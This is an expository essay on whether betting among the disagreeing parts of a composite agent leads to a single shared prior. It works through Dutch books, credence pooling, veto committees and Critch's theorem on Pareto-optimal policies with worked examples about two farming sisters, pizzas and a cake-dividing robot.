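# Whether betting among the disagreeing parts of an agent leads to one shared prior

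## Disagreeing parts, side bets and the argument for one prior

A composite agent is an agent whose choices are made by, or for, several parts, each with its own beliefs and sometimes its own goals. A business partnership is one example, and some decision theorists describe a single mind in the same way. If the parts disagree about the facts, each can expect to profit from betting against another, and the outcomes of these bets shift money or influence among them. Decision theorists and economists have studied whether the betting continues until the whole agent reasons from a single set of starting beliefs, or prior, or whether some disagreement remains.

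Suppose two sisters, Ana and Ruth, run a hay farm together. The farm is the composite agent and the sisters are its parts. Both want a good crop, and the hay needs a dry week after cutting. Ana is 80 per cent sure that the coming week will be dry, while Ruth is only 30 per cent sure. They have seen the same evidence and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. They disagree because they started with different priors.

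### Credences, priors and prices

A credence is the probability a reasoner assigns to a claim at a given time. A prior is the set of probabilities the reasoner starts from, before seeing the evidence under discussion. Bayesians keep their credences within the laws of probability and revise them by Bayes' rule. Under this rule, after a reasoner learns E, their credence in X becomes p(X and E) / p(E) (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014).

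Evidence multiplies a reasoner's odds by a factor that depends on how strongly it favours the claim. Suppose the barometer falls, and both sisters think a falling barometer is three times as likely before a wet week as before a dry one. Ana's odds on a dry week drop from 4:1 to 4:3, a credence of 57 per cent. Ruth's drop from 3:7 to 1:7, or 12.5 per cent. The sisters still disagree after applying the same rule to the same evidence.

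Credences affect action through expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the credences. Suppose hay that dries well is worth 100, spoiled hay 0, and a week's delay 50 whatever the weather. Before the barometer fell, cutting had an expected utility of 80 by Ana's credences and 30 by Ruth's, so Ana would have cut and Ruth would have waited.

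A credence also sets a price for a bet. The usual principle, which Pettigrew (2022) calls Ramsey's Thesis in *Should we agree?*, is that someone with credence p in a claim should pay any amount below pS for a ticket that pays S if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The stake S can be negative, so the principle fixes selling prices as well as buying prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls the price divided by the stake the betting quotient.

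### Why a disagreement opens a bet

A ticket pays £100 if the week is dry. Ana should buy it at any price under £80, and Ruth should sell it at any price over £30. At £55, each expects to gain £25. At any price £x between £30 and £80, Ana expects to gain £(80 − x) and Ruth £(x − 30). These gains always total £50, which is the stake multiplied by the gap between their credences. The bet is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off, by that party's own beliefs, and no party worse off.

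The bet creates no new money, so the £50 gain exists only in the sisters' expectations. If the week is dry, Ruth pays Ana £45 net, and if it is wet, Ana pays Ruth £55 net.

Dislike of risk does not remove the incentive, though it shrinks the bet. For a risk-averse buyer with wealth w and utility function u, a ticket that pays a small sum ε, at a price of x per pound of payout, changes expected utility by about ε·u′(w)·(p − x). The cost of the added risk grows only with the square of ε, so some bet is small enough to be worth taking whenever p exceeds x. Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999), in *Sharing Beliefs*, describe the general result. Among strictly risk-averse Bayesians whose holdings do not yet depend on the event, any disagreement about probabilities makes some bet a Pareto improvement, and nothing except disagreement does. (A farmer whose income falls in wet weeks has a further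 reason to trade, because a ticket on rain would insure her.)

Parties can bet on a disagreement about something neither of them cares about. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would otherwise base a decision on the answer, but once they have bet, anyone acting for both of them has to find out the year, because it determines who gets the money.

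A disagreement that comes only from private information does not open a bet in this way. If Ana and Ruth had the same prior and differed only because Ana had heard a private forecast, Ruth could learn something from Ana's eagerness to buy and should revise her price. Samet's *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (1998) gives a short proof of the exact condition, which Stephen Morris had established earlier for finite cases. Reasoners with private information have beliefs consistent with a common prior exactly when there is no bet from which all of them always expect to gain, with everyone knowing this and knowing that the others know it. The betting argument therefore concerns differences that would remain if the parties shared all their private information. Critch and Russell explicitly assume such differences, since their parties know one another's priors, have already revised their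 beliefs in light of them, and still disagree.

### The argument in four premises

1. Parts that disagree about an observable matter each expect to gain from a bet on it. (See the sections on whether the gains from betting are real and on disagreements that no bet can settle.)
2. A capable composite agent does not leave such gains untaken. (See the sections on how a committee can lose for certain, on policies that no part would trade away, and on Nash bargaining.)
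3. The bets move influence towards the part that predicts better. (See the sections on markets in which parts bet their influence and on parts that win bets by steering what happens.)
4. The movement continues until one prior governs the agent's choices. (See the sections on whether inaccurate parts lose all their influence, on the survival of several priors, and on logical induction.)

If all four hold, a capable agent made of disagreeing Bayesians ends up acting like one Bayesian with one prior.

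Support for premise 2 comes from a dispute over whether a group of agents is itself an agent. In Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Wentworth describes a market that faces two offers. Under one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms; under the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Each offer leaves one of them worse off, so that person vetoes it, and the market misses a net gain of two peppers. Soares replies that clever traders who wanted peppers would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off. Wentworth partly concedes, but points out that a pancreas and a thalamus won't make side deals over the body's energy supply. Soares accepts that many existing systems are bad at taking certain gains, but says his claim is about competent systems.

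Wentworth later came to accept much of Soares's point and, with David Lorell, wrote *Why Not Subagents?*, which extends it to contracts. Parts that can veto one another's trades have an incentive to give up some vetoes in exchange for others, using a lottery to keep the exchange fair, until the group behaves as a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell were thinking about AI. Elliott Thornley had proposed that gaps in an AI system's preferences might make it easier to build a system that lets people shut it down, but on their argument a capable system would use contracts to remove those gaps. Thornley replied that they had considered only one decision rule, under which the agent refuses any trade that some part ranks below what the agent already has. He agreed that this rule leads to losses, but argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow a different one.

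The contracting argument also assumes that the parts have the same beliefs about which offers will arrive. Wentworth and Lorell noticed this, and wrote that parts with different beliefs might find no contract that suits them all, but could make bets or buy insurance, which might rescue the conclusion. The argument for one prior takes up this suggestion, but stretches the principle. Alice and Bob end with more peppers whatever happens, whereas Ana and Ruth end with the same total as before, and at most one of them will be glad of the bet once the week is over. Someone could hold that capable agents never forgo a sure gain and still doubt that they must take every gain that exists only according to people who contradict each other.

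The parts can bet influence as well as money. A part's influence weight is the share its expected utility has in the composite agent's choice, and the weights sum to one. If each sister begins with half the influence over the farm, Ana might give Ruth 11 points of influence for a ticket that returns 20 points in a dry week. Ana would then have 59 per cent of the influence after a dry week and 39 per cent after a wet one. Premise 3 generalises from such cases and has theoretical support. Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) proves that an agent serving parties with different beliefs must shift their weights according to how well each predicts if its policy is to be Pareto-optimal. In some internal markets, the shifts reproduce Bayes' rule exactly. The weak point is the inference that a part that wins its bets predicts well. If the sisters had bet on the quality of the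 hay, Ana could have won by raking it well, even if she predicted no better than Ruth.

Premise 4 is about the long run and is much stronger than premise 3, because influence can shift towards Ana for years without her ever having all of it. Economists call the corresponding claim about traders in ordinary markets the market selection hypothesis. Whether it is true depends on details of the market and the traders' behaviour that the story of the two sisters leaves out.

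### Four meanings of "one prior"

The conclusion is ambiguous, because an agent can have "one prior" in at least four senses.

In the *mixture* sense, the agent immediately acts on a weighted average of its parts' priors. With equal weights, the farm's credence in a dry week is 55 per cent, so cutting is worth 55, waiting is worth 50, and the farm cuts. If Ana's weight were below 40 per cent, the farm would wait. This requires no betting, and both sisters keep their own priors. Averaging the priors is enough only because the sisters share a utility function. When parts want different things, the agent has to average their expected utilities instead, each computed from that part's own credences and goals.

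Premise 4 requires *concentration*, the sense in which influence gathers on a single part until the others no longer affect what the agent does. Ruth may never change her opinion of the weather, even after she has lost all her influence.

The parts' credences may instead *merge* because the parts see the same evidence. Suppose six independent signs arrive, each as telling as the falling barometer. Ana's credence in a dry week is then about 0.5 per cent and Ruth's is below 0.1 per cent. Ana's odds are still more than nine times Ruth's, as they were at the start, because every sign multiplied both by the same factor. For practical purposes, though, the sisters now agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the original general result. In the version that *Essays on Learning and Induction* gives, two Bayesians are each certain that shared evidence will bring their credences together, provided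 that their priors do not assign probability zero to different events. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* distinguishes this from Robert Aumann's work on agreement, which concerns people with a common prior and private information, whereas Blackwell and Dubins studied different priors and common information. The sisters' credences would merge just as fast if they never bet. Merging can even stop concentration before it is complete, because parts that have come to agree have no reason to bet with each other.

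Finally, the parts might *adopt* one another's priors, so that Ruth comes to think she should have started with Ana's prior, or some compromise. Betting alone does not bring this about. When Ruth loses £45 on a dry week, she learns that the week was dry, which she would have learned anyway, and she still revises her credences using her own prior. To give up that prior, she would need some reason to distrust where it came from. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses a condition of roughly this sort for a robot whose programmer wrote in its prior: the robot's beliefs, conditional on the programmer having chosen prior p, should be exactly p. This constrains what a reasoner thinks about the origin of its own prior, and a record of won and lost bets is no substitute for meeting that constraint.

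### Sharp or imprecise credences

The outcome matters for a long-running question about belief. A credence is sharp if it is one number and imprecise if it is a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a common reading on which an imprecise believer is like a committee. A set of probability functions represents the believer's state of mind, and each function represents one member's opinions.

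The farm can be such a committee. If it acts only when both sisters approve, it will buy a £100 ticket on a dry week for less than £30, sell one for more than £80, and do nothing at prices in between. If it acts on the equal mixture and is risk-neutral, it will buy below £55 and sell above £55. The range could last if the argument for one prior fails. If the argument succeeds, the parts of a capable agent would trade until the range became a single number, and imprecise credences would suggest that they hadn't finished trading.

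The parts may themselves have imprecise credences, in which case they may never start betting. Billot and colleagues studied cautious agents who judge each option by its lowest expected utility under any of their priors. Such agents do not bet against each other if they share at least one prior. If Ana's credence ran from 50 to 90 per cent and Ruth's from 20 to 60, Ana would pay at most £50 for the ticket and Ruth would accept no less than £60.

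Some defenders of imprecision would not accept a market price as an answer in any case. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that a single number is often arbitrary when many considerations conflict, and defines degrees of belief as judgements of plausibility, separate from the odds at which someone would bet. On that definition, Ana and Ruth could trade every ticket at £55 without resolving what the farm, or either sister, ought to believe about the weather.

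## How a committee of coherent parts can be made to lose for certain

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, even though the agent finds each one acceptable when it is offered. Nobody can make one against Ana or Ruth alone. Each sister's credences obey the laws of probability and she updates by Bayes' rule, so every bet she accepts has a positive expected value by her own credences, and a set of such bets must make money in at least one outcome. The farm has no such guarantee, because its bets depend on how the sisters combine their opinions, and several natural ways of combining them let an outsider take the farm's money without risk. If every farm with two priors could be exploited this way, a capable farm would need a single prior.

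### Two bettors with one purse

Suppose each sister may bet from the farm's account without asking the other. An outsider sells Ana a £100 ticket on a dry week for £75, which is £5 less than she thinks it is worth. He then buys an identical ticket from Ruth for £35, which is £5 more than she thinks it is worth. The tickets cancel out, since in a dry week the farm collects £100 on one and pays £100 on the other. The farm has paid £75 and received £35, so it loses £40 whatever the weather.

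The farm actually lost this £40, whereas the gains from a bet between the sisters are only expected gains. The outsider earned it by trading separately with two people who could have traded with each other. If Ana had bought her ticket from Ruth at £55, she would have paid £20 less, Ruth would have received £20 more, and the farm's account would not have changed. This supports the idea that disagreeing parts should bet with each other, but a rule that only one sister may place the farm's bets would also have saved the £40.

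Private information can open a similar gap between people who share a prior. *A Dutch book for group decision-making?* (2009) describes three players in the dark, each wearing a hat that is equally likely to be either of two colours. The chance that the hats do not all match is 3/4. When the light comes on, each player sees only the other two hats. At least one player must see two hats of the same colour, and her credence that the hats do not all match falls to 1/2. A bookie could sell the group a ticket in the dark for $3 that pays $4 if the hats do not all match. He could then buy one back from that player in the light for $2, making a certain profit of $1.

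*A Dutch book for group decision-making?* argues, however, that a rational player would not volunteer for that sale, whether she cares about her own winnings or the group's. Suppose the bookie wants only one seller. If all the hats match, all three players see a matching pair, and someone else will sell if she does not. Her own offer is sure to matter only if her hat is the odd one out, and then the sale loses money. Ana and Ruth cannot protect the farm this way. Their disagreement does not come from private information, so Ana still expects to gain £5 from her ticket even if she knows what Ruth has sold.

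### Voting on one claim at a time

Suppose a cousin, Ben, joins the farm, and the three partners agree to place a bet whenever a majority favours it. The week will be dry, showery or stormy. Ana gives 60 per cent to dry and 20 per cent to each of the others, Ruth gives 60 per cent to showery and 20 to each of the others, and Ben does the same for stormy. For each kind of weather, an outsider offers to buy a ticket from the farm for £25 that pays £100 if that weather occurs. Two of the three partners value any given ticket at £20, so all three sales pass by two votes to one. The farm collects £75 and must pay out £100 whatever the weather.

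The majority's prices are incoherent even though all three partners are coherent. Averaging the partners' credences fixes this, because an average of coherent credences is always coherent. Here the farm's credence in each kind of weather would be one third, and it would refuse to sell any ticket for less than £33.33.

Suppose a rule for combining credences always produces coherent credences, sets the group's credence in each claim using only the members' credences in that claim, and gives zero to whatever every member rules out. If there are at least three possible outcomes, the rule must be a weighted average, according to earlier results collected in *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014). Averages cause trouble only when the group learns something.

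### Averaging with weights that never change

Ana is sure that a certain coin lands heads with chance 0.9 on each toss, independently of the other tosses. Ruth is sure that the chance is 0.1. The farm averages their credences, gives each sister a weight of one half, and never changes the weights. Before any tosses, its credences are:

- first toss heads: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5
- both tosses heads: 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41
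- second toss heads, given that the first is heads: 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82

Suppose the first toss lands heads. By Bayes' rule, the farm's credence in a second head should now be 0.82. But neither sister has changed her mind about the second toss, since each regards the tosses as independent. The farm averages 0.9 and 0.1 again and gets 0.5.

An outsider can exploit the difference with three bets, all at prices the farm considers fair. Before the tosses, the farm pays £0.82 for a ticket that pays £1 if the second toss is heads, and the outsider agrees to refund the price if the first toss is tails. The farm also bets £0.16 at even odds that the first toss will be heads. If it is, the outsider then pays the farm £0.50 for a ticket that pays £1 if the second toss is heads.

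| The farm's gain or loss | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | First toss tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought at £0.82 | +£0.18 | −£0.82 | £0 |
| Ticket sold at £0.50 | −£0.50 | +£0.50 | no sale |
| Even bet on the first toss | +£0.16 | +£0.16 | −£0.16 |
| Total | −£0.16 | −£0.16 | −£0.16 |

The outsider does not need an opinion about the coin. He could improve each price by a penny in the farm's favour, so that the farm wanted the bets, and still make a profit. Neither sister would have accepted the whole set on her own, because Ruth thinks the £0.82 ticket is worth £0.10 and Ana would not sell a ticket she values at £0.90 for £0.50.

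Russell and colleagues describe a similar case in which all the members approve the first bet. The board of Acme Corp has two equal blocs. One gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other reverses these chances. A stockbroker offers the board a $20,000 ticket that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both blocs put the chance of that at 5/9, so they agree to buy it. A year later the anvil factory fails, and the broker offers an $18,000 ticket that pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board's average credence in that is 1/2, so it values the ticket at $18,500 and buys it. It has now spent $38,000 on two tickets that are certain to pay $37,000 in total. The broker had a matching offer ready in case the anvil factory succeeded. The board would have bought both tickets even if she had announced her plan at the start, because it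 applies its averaging rule to each bet.

### Weights that follow the evidence

The farm can keep averaging if it changes the weights. After each observation, it multiplies each sister's weight by the credence she had given to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. After a first head, Ana's weight is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and Ruth's is 0.1. The farm's credence in a second head is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, just as Bayes' rule requires. The farm no longer sells the ticket for £0.50 and the certain loss disappears. The same change would have saved Acme. After the anvil factory failed, the bloc that had believed in it would have had a weight of one third, the ticket would have been worth about $16,400 to the board, and the board would have turned it down.

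In *On the accuracy of group credences*, Pettigrew (2016) credits this formula to Howard Raiffa. He also cites a theorem of Madansky's that fixed weights do no harm only if one member has all the weight, the members gave the evidence the same probability, or they agree about what follows from it. Disagreeing parts will usually meet none of these conditions. Critch's theorem on Pareto-optimal policies implies the same shift in weights, with no reference to exploitation.

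Julia Staffel objected that the shifts can be far too large. In her example, as Pettigrew tells it, Nate and Ann are pollsters with equally accurate records over long careers, so each starts with a weight of one half. Ann gives some claim a credence of 0.8, Nate gives it 0.2, and it turns out to be true. Nate's weight drops to 0.2 after this one forecast. If he then gives a new claim 0.1 and Ann gives it 0.9, the group's credence is 0.74. Pettigrew agrees that this is counterintuitive, but points out that one good forecast from Nate could restore his weight just as quickly. He adds that an ordinary Bayesian who is unsure whether a coin's bias is 20 or 80 per cent makes equally large shifts after a single toss, even if the previous thousand tosses were evenly split.

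The coin is a good comparison if a weight measures the group's confidence that a member has the right theory. Staffel's example suggests that weights should instead measure general reliability, which one forecast barely affects. That may be the better way to treat pollsters, but a group that weighted its members this way and bet at its average credences could be made to lose for certain, just as the farm could.

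Pettigrew also answers Elkin and Wheeler's Dutch book against averaging itself. Both sisters regard the tosses as independent. If the farm follows that view, it might price a £1 ticket on two heads at 0.5 × 0.5, or £0.25. But averaging the sisters' credences in two heads gives a price of £0.41, so the farm could buy the ticket at £0.41, sell it at £0.25 and lose £0.16. Pettigrew replies that the farm has no reason to quote the lower price, because someone who knows that the tosses do not influence each other but does not know the coin's bias should still treat a first head as evidence about the second toss. This seems right, since the farm loses only if it prices the same ticket by two methods, which is the mistake the sisters made when they bet separately.

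Geometric pooling is another way to average, and it needs no change in the weights. With equal weights, a group of two multiplies its members' credences in each complete outcome, takes the square root, and rescales the results to sum to one. For two heads, the square root of 0.81 × 0.01 is 0.09. Each of the other three sequences also comes to 0.09, so the farm gives all four a credence of 1/4. It treats the coin as fair both before and after the first toss, and the outsider's scheme fails. But the farm now gives a credence of 0.5 to getting one head and one tail, while both sisters give it only 0.18. The farm would pay £0.49 for a ticket that pays £1 on that result, even though both sisters value the ticket at £0.18.

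Russell and colleagues prove that a group of two cannot avoid this kind of trade-off if its credences depend only on its members' present credences. No rule that sets the group's credences this way can treat the members alike, obey Bayes' rule, and keep every credence the members share. The farm with changing weights avoids the trade-off because its credences also depend on how well each member has predicted so far. Ana's credence in a head on the second toss is 0.9 both before and after the first head, and Ruth's is 0.1, but the farm's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.82 because the first head shifts weight toward Ana.

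Even if the weights can change, averaging fails when the sisters learn different things. In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich argues that a fully Bayesian group should often update on information that only one member has. If only Ana sees the first toss land heads, the farm should become certain of it, but no average that gives Ruth any weight will reach probability 1 until Ana tells her.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

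The farm can also avoid all of these losses without settling on a single price, by betting only when both sisters approve. Every bet it accepts then looks good by Ana's credences, and no set of such bets can lose in every outcome. In the coin example, Ruth would have vetoed the £0.82 ticket.

Committees like this first appeared in the debate about agents' parts as a way to describe preferences. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth imagines an agent that prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, but never swaps one of those two for the other. No utility function over pizzas describes this agent. If it valued the two toppings equally, it would swap them freely. A committee can describe it if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and each can veto any swap. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as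 long as they do not run in a circle. He left out uncertainty and called the extension to a committee of Bayesians a wide-open problem.

Wentworth and Lorell's later argument that the members would trade away their vetoes rests on a similar example. John likes pepperoni pizza best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They receive random offers to swap pizzas. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes block the route through anchovy. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David draw lots before the offers begin. John gives up his veto over anchovy with one probability, and David gives up his veto over pepperoni with another. They choose these probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before but sometimes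 get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which leaves both better off.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley suggested that the members could look ahead instead of writing a contract. If John and David can see that an offer of pepperoni will follow the anchovy, they can accept both swaps without one. If they can't, they won't know that they missed anything, so they will have no reason to write a contract. The benefit of a contract also depends on which offers are likely. Suppose that choosing option A means missing a later improvement on A half the time, and that the same is true of B. The parts will then miss an improvement half the time, whichever option they agree to favour.

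Thornley had made a broader case in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which criticises the claim, common in writing on AI safety, that any agent must maximise expected utility or else fall into strategies that leave it worse off. The usual argument against incomplete preferences involves a pair of trades. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, and has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with something worse than it started with. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming, this policy never requires it to act against a preference.

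This defence concerns an agent's preferences, so it does not help the farm that averaged with fixed weights. Both sisters wanted more money, and they lost £0.16 because the farm's credences did not follow Bayes' rule. Thornley makes the same distinction, noting that Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's credences but not its preferences. The pizza contract does not settle the sisters' disagreement either, since it works only for parts that already have the same beliefs.

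### Missing a certain gain

A farm with vetoes cannot be made to lose for certain, but it can miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose an outsider announces that he will offer two bets on the coming week, one after the other. A bet against a dry week loses £10 if the week is dry and wins £15 if it is wet. A bet on a dry week wins £15 if it is dry and loses £10 if it is wet.

| | Ana expects | Ruth expects |
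|---|---|---|
| Bet against a dry week | −£5 | +£7.50 |
| Bet on a dry week | +£10 | −£2.50 |
| Both bets | +£5 | +£5 |

Ana vetoes one bet, Ruth vetoes the other, and the farm misses a certain £5.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used a pair of bets like this to argue that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise credences. His main premise is that someone must accept at least one of the bets if she cares only about money, knows that both offers are coming and will not change her opinion between them. Someone with a sharp credence in a dry week will always do so, because the bet against it is attractive at any credence below 60 per cent and the bet on it is attractive at any credence above 40. But someone whose credence ranges from 10 to 80 per cent seems free to turn down each bet.

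Elga considers several rules that would forbid her to refuse both bets. She could bet at the midpoint of her range, 45 per cent, but then she must value a $100 ticket at exactly $45, and Elga thinks evidence too vague to support an exact credence is also too vague to support an exact price. Her range could narrow whenever she acts, but then putting on a rain poncho would make her more confident of rain, though her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Or she could refuse one bet and plan to accept the other. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting the last bet has the same consequences for Sally whether or not she refused an earlier one, so he sees no reason for her to treat the two situations differently.

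Elga later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that one rule escapes the argument. An agent following it judges each option by its lowest expected value across her range of credences, and foresees her own later choices. Suppose her range runs from 30 to 80 per cent, the sisters' two credences. If she has accepted the bet against a dry week, her lowest expectation is −£5 if she stops there and +£5 if she adds the other bet, so she will add it. If she has refused the bet against a dry week, she will refuse the other too, because its lowest expectation is −£2.50. Looking ahead, she sees that accepting the first bet leads to £5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so she accepts both bets without having a sharp credence. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend this rule against Elga's objection. As Elga points out, though, the rule sometimes requires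 an agent to pay to avoid learning something relevant. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply more generally that Elga assumes too much about how rational choices must fit together over time.

Looking ahead does not secure the certain gain when each sister has a veto. Once the farm has accepted the bet against a dry week, Ruth expects £7.50 from it, so she would veto the second bet, which would reduce her gain to £5. Ana foresees this, expects to lose £5 on the first bet alone, and vetoes it. The sisters need a binding agreement that neither will veto the second bet if the farm has taken the first. Each gains £5 from such an agreement, and neither has to change her credence. Elga's objection to planning is also weaker here than it was for Sally, because Ruth made her promise to someone else, who relied on it. The agreement covers only this pair of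 bets, so Ruth could still veto the bet on a dry week if it were offered by itself. The farm can therefore collect every certain gain of this kind and still have no single credence in a dry week.

### Many priors are safe

If a farm quotes a single price for each ticket, its prices must be coherent and follow Bayes' rule as evidence arrives to avoid a sure loss. It therefore acts as if it had one prior from the beginning, even if the sisters never bet with each other and never change their minds. If that prior is an average of the sisters' priors, the weights must shift as they did after the coin toss. But avoiding Dutch books doesn't determine the starting weights, or even require the farm to use the sisters' priors at all.

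Russell and colleagues describe a rule under which a group picks a prior at the outset and updates it on the members' shared evidence. The prior could be one member's, an average of everyone's, or one generated at random. The sisters could take theirs from an old almanac that gives a dry week a 5 per cent chance. The farm would then be willing to sell £100 tickets on a dry week for £10 each. No outsider could be sure of making money from it, yet Ana would expect every sale to lose £70 and Ruth would expect it to lose £20. Both sisters would still want to throw the almanac away, because each would expect some other policy to do better.

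## Policies that no part would trade away, and why their weights follow prediction

Both sisters would vote to replace the almanac's prior. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no change could win such a unanimous vote, because any change that one party expects to be better for her, another expects to be worse for her. Andrew Critch's theorem in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* describes what all Pareto-optimal policies have in common, and it allows the parties to have different goals as well as different beliefs. Critch and Russell restated it in the same year. They call the parties principals because the parties are separate from the machine that acts for them, but the mathematics is the same for the parts of a single agent.

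### Two principals and one cake

Two principals are about to hand a decision to a machine. They agree on which actions it can take, which readings its sensors can return and how many steps it will run for. They may disagree about everything else. Each has her own probabilities for how the machine's actions will change the world and for the readings that will result, and her own utility function over the whole course of events. (Critch writes each outlook as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps and has only imperfect readings to go on.)

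A policy specifies what the machine does after every possible history of readings and actions. The principals choose it before the machine starts. The policy and the principals' beliefs are common knowledge, meaning each principal knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. It can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0. The robot's sensor will report that the cake is either red or green. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the reading will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

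Suppose they instruct the robot to give Alice the whole cake if the reading is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob expects the same. Each would expect only 20 if the robot split the cake regardless of the reading, so both prefer the first policy, which amounts to a bet on the sensor.

The bet is attractive only because they disagree so strongly. Half a cake is worth two thirds of a whole one, so each of them must be more than two thirds sure of winning to prefer the bet to sharing. If Alice were only 60 per cent sure of red and Bob only 60 per cent sure of green, the bet would be worth 18 to each, less than the 20 each would get from sharing.

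### Why every such policy maximises a weighted sum

The robot has nine deterministic policies, since it can take any of three actions after each of two readings. Five of them are Pareto-optimal.

| If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
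| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |

Each of the other four, including the equal split, is worse for both principals than some policy in the table.

The robot can also pick one of these policies at random at the start and keep to it. An even lottery between the first and third rows, for example, gives Alice 28.5 and Bob 13.5. On a graph with Alice's expectation along one axis and Bob's along the other, each of these policies is a point, and the lotteries fill the space between the points to form a solid polygon without dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right-hand edge.

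Because the polygon has no dents, a ruler laid against any point on that edge can leave the whole shape on one side. The slope of the ruler gives a pair of weights, w_A for Alice and w_B for Bob, and the policy at that point has the highest possible value of

w_A × (Alice's expected utility) + w_B × (Bob's expected utility).

Each expectation uses that principal's own beliefs. Conversely, a policy that maximises such a sum with two positive weights is Pareto-optimal, because any change that helped one principal without hurting the other would raise the sum. If Bob's weight is zero, the policy may waste something that Bob could have had without hurting Alice. With equal weights, the bet scores 27 and the equal split scores 20. The bet remains the best policy as long as Alice's weight is between 2/11 and 9/11.

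### A reasoner who is unsure whose outlook is right

The weighted sum is also the expected utility of an imaginary reasoner who believes that somebody tossed a biased coin before the robot started and hid the result. With probability w_A the coin came up for Alice, in which case the world works as Alice thinks it does and her utility function is the right one to maximise. With probability w_B the same holds for Bob. The reasoner's expected utility is w_A times Alice's expectation plus w_B times Bob's. Every Pareto-optimal policy is therefore the best policy for such a reasoner, given some bias of the coin.

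Neither principal believes in the coin. Alice, for example, does not think that a red reading would make her appetite matter more than Bob's. Critch calls the coin a fiction that ties facts to values, but he speculates that something like it might explain the familiar feeling of discovering the answer to a moral question. A person who was roughly serving several outlooks at once would shift towards one set of values as evidence came in, and the shift might feel like such a discovery.

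The coin is useful because it reduces a problem about two people to one about a single Bayesian, who only has to work out how the coin landed.

### How the weights change

Suppose the machine has taken actions a and received readings o. By Bayes' rule, the imaginary reasoner's credence that the coin came up for principal j is now proportional to

w_j × P_j(o given do(a)).

Rescaled to sum to one, these figures are the new weights.

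The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. P_j(o given do(a)) is the probability that principal j would give to the readings if someone had fixed the actions from outside in advance. The machine's own choices don't shift weight between the principals. Both know the policy, so they assign the same probability to the machine's next action given the record so far, and those probabilities cancel when the weights are compared. If a machine on the sisters' farm irrigates a field, Ana gains no weight for having expected it to, but she does gain weight if the soil sensor then returns a reading that she thought more likely than Ruth did.

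If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red reading raises Alice's weight to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If both had been only 60 per cent sure of their predictions, Alice's weight would have risen to 0.6 and the scores would have been 18, 20 and 12, so the robot would have split the cake. The weights change after every reading on which the principals disagreed, but the robot's action changes only if the weights shift far enough.

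The full theorem defines the policy recursively. At each step the machine chooses the action that maximises the weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, using their current weights and assuming that it will follow the rest of the policy afterwards. Its designers can calculate the policy by working backwards from the last step. The result holds for any number of principals. A principal who gave probability zero to something that then happens permanently loses all her weight.

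The same multiplication protected the farm's averages from an outsider, but here it follows from the principals' wish to make every change they all agree is an improvement. The next section describes how parts that bet their influence in an internal market can arrive at it by a third route.

### Why fixed weights cannot match the bet

Suppose instead that the robot gives Alice a weight of r and Bob a weight of 1 − r regardless of the reading, and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum after seeing the reading. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r).

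If r is below 1/3, Bob always gets the cake and Alice expects nothing. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits it and each expects 20. At exactly 1/3, giving the cake to Bob ties with splitting it. The robot could break the tie according to the colour, but Alice would still never get more than half, so she could expect at most 20. The same reasoning applies to Bob when r is 2/3 or more, so no value of r gives both principals 27.

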